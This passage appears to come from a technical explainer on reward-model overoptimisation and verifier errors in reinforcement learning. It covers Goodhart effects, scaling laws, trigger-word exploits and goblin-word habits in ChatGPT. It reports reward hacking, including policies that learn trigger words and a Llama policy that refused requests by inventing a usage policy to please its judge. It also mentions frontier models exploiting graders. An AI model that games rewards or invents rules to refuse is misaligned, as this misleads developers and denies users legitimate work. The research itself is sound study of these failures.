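This test requires a way to decide which outputs are valid, and many tasks have none. When the Olmo 3 base model wrote 16 stories from one prompt, they amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories. The final Think and Instruct models produced about 2.6, although a language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. On PRISM, which includes questions about values and contested topics, the Think version lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Some of the lost answers may have been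 incoherent, but others may have been legitimate opinions. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures show when answers become more alike, but not which viewpoints have disappeared.

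## What happens when a reward model is optimised too far

A reward model's score is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the quality the developer actually wants. Suppose the two differ only by a random error that has nothing to do with quality:

score = quality + error

Suppose a reward model's score is an output's quality plus an error, where the two are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution across the generator's outputs. The error averages zero, so the score of a randomly chosen output is right on average. The highest-scoring of 16 outputs is overrated on average, because a favourable error helps an output come first. Its expected score is about 2.50, but its expected quality is only 1.25, because quality and error vary equally and each contributes half of the score. A perfect judge would have picked an output with an expected quality of 1.77.

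For normal distributions centred on zero, the general rule is

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the error had a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of a high score would be real.

Overrating alone does not make more selection harmful. In this example, the winner's true quality is always half its score and keeps rising with the number of candidates. Overoptimisation, in which the true reward stalls or falls as the proxy reward rises, requires a different kind of error. Suppose one output in 1,000 is of a kind the reward model never saw in training, with a quality of −2 and a score of 10. Such an output wins whenever it appears, and the last column of the table shows the effect.

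| Candidates | Expected score, normal errors | Expected quality, normal errors | Expected quality with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | −2.00 |

A developer who tested the reward model on a few hundred random outputs would probably never see the flaw. It has little effect when the reward model is used to pick the best of 16 candidates, but with 1,000 candidates it makes the selected output worse than a random one.

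### Heavy-tailed errors

Quality can also stop improving when errors are independent of it, if very large errors are common enough. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and error. If both are normally distributed, a very high score usually means that both are fairly large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, a very high score almost always comes from an enormous error, so it is almost no evidence of high quality.

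Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that under these conditions, the expected quality of outputs above a score threshold returns to the average of all outputs as the threshold rises. They also prove that a KL penalty need not help. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. A policy could raise the probability of outputs with errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, and leave the rest almost unchanged. The average score would rise by more than 10, while the KL divergence would be only about 0.15. Raising the probability of errors above a million to one in 100,000 would increase the score as much for a divergence of about 0.0003, and true quality would hardly change in either case.

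Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality and that quality has no upper limit. The result can fail if the errors average zero at every level of quality but are not independent of it. In one of their counterexamples, scores are exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling outputs with lucky errors, so selection ends up not improving quality.

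To see which case applies in practice, they used two open reward models to score tens of thousands of random or model-written sequences, and searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The rewards looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous and no search can cover all possible texts. They therefore suspect that the drops in quality seen in experiments come from errors that depend on quality, as in the last column of the table.

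### The founding experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this rise and fall. Paying people to judge enough outputs would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using the gold model's scores as the true reward.

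They expressed the amount of optimisation as the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n this needs no measurement. Rank all possible outputs by score on a scale u from 0 to 1. The winner's position has density n u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of this density gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n if no two outputs tie in reward, and at most that otherwise. This formula gives about 1.8 for n = 16 and 10 for n = 60,000, so each further unit of KL requires nearly three times as many candidates.

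With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, measured from the starting model's average, follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, which differ between the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks:

- For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). The whole gain is gone at twice that d, or four times the KL.
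- For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of β times that d. The gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak d, or 7.4 times the KL.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

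In the example with normal errors, quality rises almost in proportion to d, so β would be close to zero. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to outputs unlike the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length has stopped improving them.

Larger proxies had a smaller β and a higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Enlarging the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters reduced the gain from optimisation, since the larger model started better, but the peak stayed at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so the same KL doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

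Later experiments found the same pattern with newer models. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied best-of-n to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning problems with known answers, so they could measure correctness instead of a gold score. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

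*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and smaller Qwen3 models as proxies. When the proxy scored without reasoning first, the policy's proxy reward rose while its gold score eventually fell. Proxies that reasoned before scoring led to high gold scores, but the outputs showed that a Llama policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then declare the refusal appropriate. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, these outputs beat those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. A gold judge is still a proxy for human judgement, and in this case its scores hid the overoptimisation.

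### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and a KL budget B. However the developer uses the data, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

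σ √(2 × min{B, log(1 + 2pM)})

Each term in the minimum comes from a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the developer picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected maximum of N such draws is at most σ√(2 log N). A KL budget of B also limits selection, to roughly the best of e^B outputs. Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-chosen dataset and proxy can come within a constant factor of the bound, even with noisy preference labels.

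Extra comparisons raise the ceiling slowly because it depends on the logarithm of their number. If 1 + 2pM is 30,000, its logarithm is 10.3 and the ceiling is 4.54σ. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise the logarithm to 14.9 and the ceiling by about a fifth, to 5.46σ. A larger KL budget raises the ceiling only while B is below log(1 + 2pM), so a developer should let the budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The bound applies only to the height of the peak and can't be used to predict how quickly quality falls beyond it.

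To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy without label noise, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest scores, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across model sizes, noisy labels and a simulated form of KL-penalised training, the √(log M) fit explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation.

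These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They are weaker evidence for √(log M) over log M, which explained 99.0% in the first case and fitted slightly better when the smallest proxy had noisy labels. The fitted lines also include a constant, so a hundredfold increase need not produce a proportional gain of exactly a fifth. Every prompt in the training data came with 300 comparisons, so the experiment increased M by adding prompts. Collecting more comparisons for the same prompts might help less. The experiment did not use reinforcement learning or labels from people.

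### Direct preference methods

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model, but they overoptimise too. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty expresses the reward in terms of the policy p and its starting point p₀:

r(x) = β log( p(x) / p₀(x) ) + constant

DPO substitutes this expression into the formula for fitting a reward model to comparisons. The constant cancels, and DPO adjusts the policy p directly. The policy therefore contains an implicit reward model, and errors in that reward model become errors in the policy.

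Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, though a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest showed little decline when trained with IPO. Discouraging long answers changed the curve, but the win rate still fell.

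These methods never sample from the policy during training, so the explanation differs from the one for reinforcement learning. The loss depends only on the relative probabilities of answers in the dataset. Suppose one annotator prefers answer A to B and another prefers B to A. If the starting policy gave A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. The loss is therefore the same whether the trained policy gives each 50% or gives each almost nothing and puts nearly all its probability on an answer C that nobody rated. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues saw all three methods shift probability to unseen sequences in this way.

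### KL penalties

The usual defence against overoptimisation is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model. This limits the damage from a bad proxy, but it also preserves the starting model's mistakes along with its strengths. Suppose the starting model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, and the reward model correctly scores the right answer one point higher. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the optimal policy gives the right answer 64% of the time. With a stronger penalty of β = 5, that falls to 45%.

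Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty raised the proxy score for a given KL without improving the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping training earlier, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out because it did not improve their policies. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that some recent large training runs with rule-based rewards also omit it, and argues for correcting the reward instead.

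One alternative is to reset the reference model to the current policy at intervals, so that the penalty limits how far the policy moves between resets but not how far it moves overall. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that such resets work better than a fixed reference, and that starting with a weaker penalty does not reproduce the benefit. The paper's own method penalises large gradients during training, which worked better than a KL penalty or no penalty in both RLHF and mathematics experiments.

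### Ensembles and pessimism

Averaging reward models, like averaging judges, reduces only the errors they don't share. If the earlier example with 16 candidates used the average of five reward models whose errors had a correlation of 0.4, close to what Kohli measured among judges, the variance of the error would fall from 1 to 0.52. The winner's expected quality would rise from 1.25 to 1.43, and its score would overstate its quality by 0.74 on average, down from 1.25. Five models with independent errors would raise the expected quality to 1.61, but with a correlation of 0.4, even an unlimited number of models would raise it only to 1.49.

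Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found a similar imbalance in a small test on GSM8K. Averaging the scores of five judges overrated the selected answers much less than using a single judge did, but it raised the share of correct selections by only 2.8 percentage points, to 10%. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores, such as taking the lowest or weighting judges by their error patterns, selected clearly better answers than the plain average. The generator was weak and solved only 41% of the problems even once in 32 attempts, which left little room for improvement and makes small differences hard to detect.

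An ensemble of judges provably can't reveal the errors its members share. If every judge overrates confident answers by one point, their scores are the same as if confident answers really were one point better. Disagreement between the judges measures only their individual errors, so detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as known answers.

Pessimistic methods go further and lower the score of an output when the reward is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several existing rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

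adjusted reward = −β log( average of e^(−r/β) )

The average is over the plausible rewards for one output, such as the scores from an ensemble, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The adjusted reward approaches the ordinary mean as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Scores of 2, 2 and −4 have a mean of 0, but with β = 1 the adjusted reward is −2.9. If all three reward models share an error and score a bad output 2, the adjusted reward is also 2.

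Yu and colleagues measure uncertainty without an ensemble. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtract the network's prediction error from the score, assuming the network will predict unfamiliar answers badly. On GSM8K this raised peak accuracy from 79.3% to 82.6%, and accuracy with 512 candidates from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, where the small network had seen no training examples, accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%.

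On BigBench-Hard, choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked better than relying on the reward model, and accuracy stayed at 22.1% with 512 candidates. But if a developer penalised unfamiliar answers when selecting training data, the penalty would also tend to remove unusual correct ones, as a confidence filter does.

A simpler precaution is to select less aggressively. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which increasingly strong selection on an imperfect proxy must lower the true reward. It also describes a method for finding the best selection strength, and this method clearly outperformed ordinary best-of-n.

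### Fresh comparisons

If reward models fail on outputs unlike their training data, developers can collect new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting a distance d into k rounds with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gain becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Under these assumptions the highest achievable gain is proportional to k, so four rounds would give four times the gain of one.

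Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds and found much smaller returns. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL. For most methods, however, the improvements faded after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained with every method they tried.

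The best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original version each time. Pooling also gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first, so the freshness of the data doesn't explain the whole gain. When Wolf and colleagues kept the dataset at a constant size, the results were still better than in the first round but worse than with pooling. Averaging the reward models from all rounds was little better than using the latest one, except with the larger reward models. Policies that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

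In this experiment the fresh labels were correct by definition, because the gold model defined the true reward. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own setup also leaves out any gap between what annotators choose and what people want. If annotators consistently prefer answers that only look right, training on more of their comparisons will make the reward model better at predicting this mistaken preference.

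## How verifier errors shape reinforcement learning

Many verifiers return only a pass or a fail, so in RLVR an answer usually earns a reward of 1 or 0. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. A single number combines them:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate. In the earlier example, the filter had a J of 0.90 for common questions and 0.45 for rare ones.

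Suppose the errors are random, so that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

average reward = false-positive rate + J × c

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The first term is the same for every answer, so the subtraction cancels it. This leaves the signal a perfect verifier would give, multiplied by J. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the signal's size but not its direction.

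Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does over a whole training run. If w is the share of the model's answers to a question that are wrong, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in the simplest version of their model w changes at a rate proportional to

−(J/σ) w² (1 − w)²

Training drives the share of wrong answers, w, toward zero when J is above zero and toward 1 when J is below zero. When J is zero, training has no systematic direction. While J is above zero, random errors therefore change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, unless w starts at 1, because then there is no correct answer to reinforce. Repeated filtering has the same threshold at J = 0. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the acceptance rate for correct answers divided by the rate for wrong ones, and that ratio is above 1 exactly when J is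 above zero.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
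| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction each time. The runs covered the data only twice, so they don't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up. With a KL penalty, they wouldn't catch up even in theory, because the share of wrong answers settles at a level that depends on J.

False positives also do more harm than false negatives at the same J. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards may explain part of this. When a weak model is trained with a verifier that rejects most correct answers, few answers are rewarded, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it enlarges the signal. For a question the model gets right 12.8% of the time, with groups of eight answers, the average signal is about a quarter larger in the third row of the table than in the fourth.

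### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The formula treats the error rates as fixed, but a verifier's errors often depend on a feature of the answer, such as its format or wording, and a model can learn to produce or avoid that feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding them to a verifier that was otherwise always right.

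Two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, were trained to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. Training lasted 500 steps, and at each step the model gave four answers to each of 64 new questions. The difficulty was set so that both models began with roughly 20% of answers correct and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier. Some of the faulty verifiers made random errors. Others rejected correct answers in a certain format, accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct one, or accepted any answer that contained a particular word.

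They distinguish four outcomes:

- Ideal: the verifier makes practically no errors, and accuracy rises as it should.
- Delay: accuracy rises more slowly but ends at a similar level.
- Plateau: accuracy rises and then stops at a clearly lower level.
- Collapse: accuracy eventually falls, often to almost nothing.

The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
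| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

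Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still well behind after 500 steps when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false positives did much more damage. The plateaus in the Qwen column may even overstate the benefit of training, since the untrained model already reached 53.3% when sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

Early in training, an ordinary attempt at a sum earned a reward about one time in five, while an answer with the trigger word always earned one, so training favoured whatever kind of answer contained the word. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start and then did the sum, mostly correctly. Once nearly every answer in a group contained the word, they all received the same reward, which left nothing to learn from, and accuracy stopped rising. When the trigger word was "python", the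 model wrote something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output. Training rewarded this habit, and the model stopped doing the arithmetic.

The J formula can't predict this collapse because it assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of being accepted. If a verifier's only error is accepting wrong answers, its J never drops below zero, so under the formula accuracy should never fall systematically.

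The pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, but it depended on what the model already tended to write. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never produced the word "python" during training and learned normally with the same faulty verifier.

### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

Egashira and colleagues show that a verifier's error rates on the model's outputs before training, which a developer would probably measure, can be a misleading guide to how training will go. One of their verifiers rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false-negative rate started near 100% and J near zero. Training was slow at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write English that the language detector misclassified. Both then improved at arithmetic. Other verifiers had a very low false-positive rate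 at the start and still caused total collapse.

Two other quantities predicted the outcome better: how often the trigger appears in the model's answers before training, and the trigger's conditional advantage, which measures whether answers containing the trigger tend to be better or worse than the model's other answers to the same question. To calculate the conditional advantage, Egashira and colleagues score each answer with the perfect verifier, subtract the group's average and divide by its standard deviation, then average the results over the answers that contain the trigger. If one of four answers is correct, its normalised score is 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. A trigger that appears in two of the wrong answers then has a conditional advantage of −0.58, while one that appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer has 0.58.

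They tried 51 three-word phrases as triggers, with one training run for each. Four of the OLMo runs show how the two quantities combine:

| Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase associated with wrong answers leads to collapse. In the first run, the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over. A rarer one tends to disappear as the model gets better at the task, before the false rewards can reinforce it. Phrases associated with correct answers become more common as correct answers do, so they lead to a plateau whether they are common or rare at first. The first and third phrases would have given the verifier similar error rates before training, yet one run ended at 2% and the other at 68%.

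Reducing a verifier's errors can also make training results worse. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the verifier that accepted answers close to the truth, so that it accepted only answers that were too high or only answers that were too low. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward pushed all the answers in one direction. Similarly, in the regression analysis of filtering, the centre of the accepted range determined the end point, and the width affected only how quickly it was reached.

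The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the model didn't exploit the word. Conditional advantage would be hard to use in practice because the developer must already suspect a particular trigger and have correct verdicts on a sample of answers.

### What the training record can't reveal

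Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when reward rises while correctness falls. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. If it accepts a share A of all answers, and a share h of those are wrong, then

share of all answers that are correct = A(1 − h)

Suppose the acceptance rate, A, rises from 50% to 80% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong, h, rises from 10% to 50%. The average reward rises by 30 points, but the share of correct answers falls from 45% to 40%. Reward and correctness diverge like this whenever the loss from a rising h exceeds the gain from a rising A during training.

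The growth of h can reinforce itself. Wrong answers that pass the verifier contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so training pushes harder towards them as that share grows. An opposing effect can outweigh this push if the changes that raise the probability of correct answers relative to rejected ones also raise it relative to accepted wrong ones.

Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer can't detect accepted errors from the training record alone, even if it includes every prompt, answer, reward and gradient. If all the accepted answers are correct in one case and some are wrong in another, but the verifier gives the same rewards in both, training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. Any test based on that record would therefore raise false alarms in the first case as often as it detected errors in the second. The same argument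 shows that no method using only this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Developers need other information, such as human checks of some accepted answers or occasional use of a correct verifier.

The theorem allows any pattern of correct and wrong answers. In practice, an engineer would become suspicious if every answer began with the same odd word, but would be relying on outside knowledge of what good answers look like.

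### Studies that found little harm

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for all answers to randomly chosen questions. With 40% of rewards reversed (J = 0.2), accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were reversed. At 50% (J = 0), training failed. Llama-3.1-8B was much less robust to reversed rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, it collapsed at 30% (J = 0.4), where the theory predicts only slower learning.

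Lv and colleagues also rewarded Qwen for using stock reasoning phrases, without checking its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before giving an answer. If a reward that ignores correctness can produce nearly the whole gain, the model could already do most of this mathematics, and its tolerance of noisy rewards is weak evidence about learning from a noisy verifier.

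Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, the set of short programming problems, and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. This reverses the learning signal, so if it happens with probability p, the average signal is

(1 − p) × signal − p × signal = (1 − 2p) × signal

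which agrees with J when both error rates are p. The average score was within 1 point of the error-free 89.0% for the tested noise rates up to 20%, and 2 points below it at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Errors in individual answers did more harm than reversals of whole groups, although J was the same. At a 10% error rate, individual errors lowered the best scores of two models by 3 to 5 points, while group reversals lowered them by about 1 point or less. Most of these settings had only one or two runs. The reason may again lie in how GRPO compares answers. Suppose all eight answers to a question are correct. Reversing the whole group leaves the rewards equal, so the model learns nothing. If the verifier wrongly rejects one answer, that answer gets a strong penalty of −2.65 and the others get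 a small bonus. With a 10% error rate, at least one such error occurs in 57% of these groups. Lv and colleagues had expected errors in single answers to matter less than errors in whole questions, but they used an algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group.

Plesner and colleagues resampled the errors each time a question came up, so the model could not learn to rely on them. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge gave a best score of 87.1%, close to the 90.0% with real tests, but a 4-billion-parameter judge gave only 70.4%. These are single runs, and the smaller judge's errors differed in both number and kind.

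### Leaky tests and detectable flaws

Real test suites make persistent errors, because a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of these errors in an experiment with a preregistered main analysis. One group of runs trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems with the original tests, about three per problem. The other used a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Each group had five runs of 400 steps.

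The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward than the larger set, but models trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out problems. The upper bound on this loss was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Zhang then examined the 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the larger set. About 48% were wrong. Most of the others had failed because of faults in the larger set or other problems with the testing.

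The model had many chances to learn from these errors, because in about 12% of the groups where some program passed, every passing program was a false positive. Yet the share of false positives did not grow over the 400 steps. It also did not grow in 800-step runs with two other small models, although the test of one of them could have missed a moderate rise. The models already produced the same kinds of wrong output before training. On the problem with the most persistent false positives of this kind, all 55 wrong programs were different.

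A program that wrongly passes three weak tests for one problem usually won't pass the tests for the next, whereas a trigger word satisfies the verifier on every question, so each reward strengthens the same habit. That difference would explain the small effect, but the experiment didn't test it directly, and larger models or longer training might lead to a more general way of passing weak tests.

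Models do not always exploit flaws in the questions. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) audited GooseReason-0.7M, a set of multiple-choice questions that developers made by removing a passage from a real document and asking a model to write wrong alternatives. Only the correct option is original text, so a model could learn to spot it instead of reasoning. Given one original and one synthetic option, a simple classifier that ignored meaning would rank them correctly about 56% of the time, slightly better than chance.

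Xin trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B on the original questions and another on a version with all the options reworded. Xin then tested both models on questions with every option reworded, and again with the original wording of one wrong option restored. If training on the original questions had taught a shortcut, restoring that wording should have hurt the first model more. The first model's accuracy fell by 2.1 points and the second's by 2.7. This is weak evidence that the flaw is harmless, because Xin trained each model once for only 60 steps. The first model had hardly learned the task, let alone a subtle shortcut, since it scored 28% on unmodified questions, where guessing gives 25%.

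### How the results fit together

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes the claim that models can learn almost as well from incorrect labels as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang found correct labels in training data that earlier work had described as 100% incorrect. After they removed these, models trained on the incorrect labels performed 8–10% worse on mathematics benchmarks than models trained on clean data. When the task was to turn questions into database queries, real annotators' mistakes lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

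Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies reconciles most of these results by distinguishing between types of error. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower the final accuracy when training uses a KL penalty or a fixed budget. Wrong labels that favour a model's typical mistakes, such as Zhu and Kang's labels, steadily reduce accuracy as their number grows. False positives that the model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. The survey concludes that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

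The choice between a rule and a judge therefore depends on whether training can exploit their errors, as well as on their accuracy. In one study in the survey, a rule-based checker for MATH-500 rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% and accepted 33.6%. J is about 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the language model. Both values are positive, so training with either would eventually reach the same result if the errors were random. But some judges accept answers that contain no solution, and a model can learn to produce such answers during training. With one such judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the same empty phrase. With another, 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed, so a developer who had done only one run could easily have thought the judge was safe.

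The survey also describes a result that J doesn't explain. Random rewards, for which J is zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Most other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the model may have seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Lv and colleagues used a related Qwen model and the same benchmark, which is another reason for caution about the tolerance they found.

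Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most of the studies concerned mathematics, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi take their distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, who used a single arithmetic task and errors of their own design. They compare only the direction of the effects, because the studies' methods differ too much to compare their size. They found no studies of how verifier errors affect the training of agents on long tasks, where a model may be able to alter the tests. The evidence on agents comes from audits. In one audit, 13 frontier models exploited script-based graders of tool use at rates from 0% to 22.3%.

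## How habits pass to later models through training data

A habit can outlast the reward that produced it, because developers train later models on the outputs of earlier ones. The best-documented case in a deployed product is a habit involving goblins.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit through several versions of its models. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so the average number of mentions per response was about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it.

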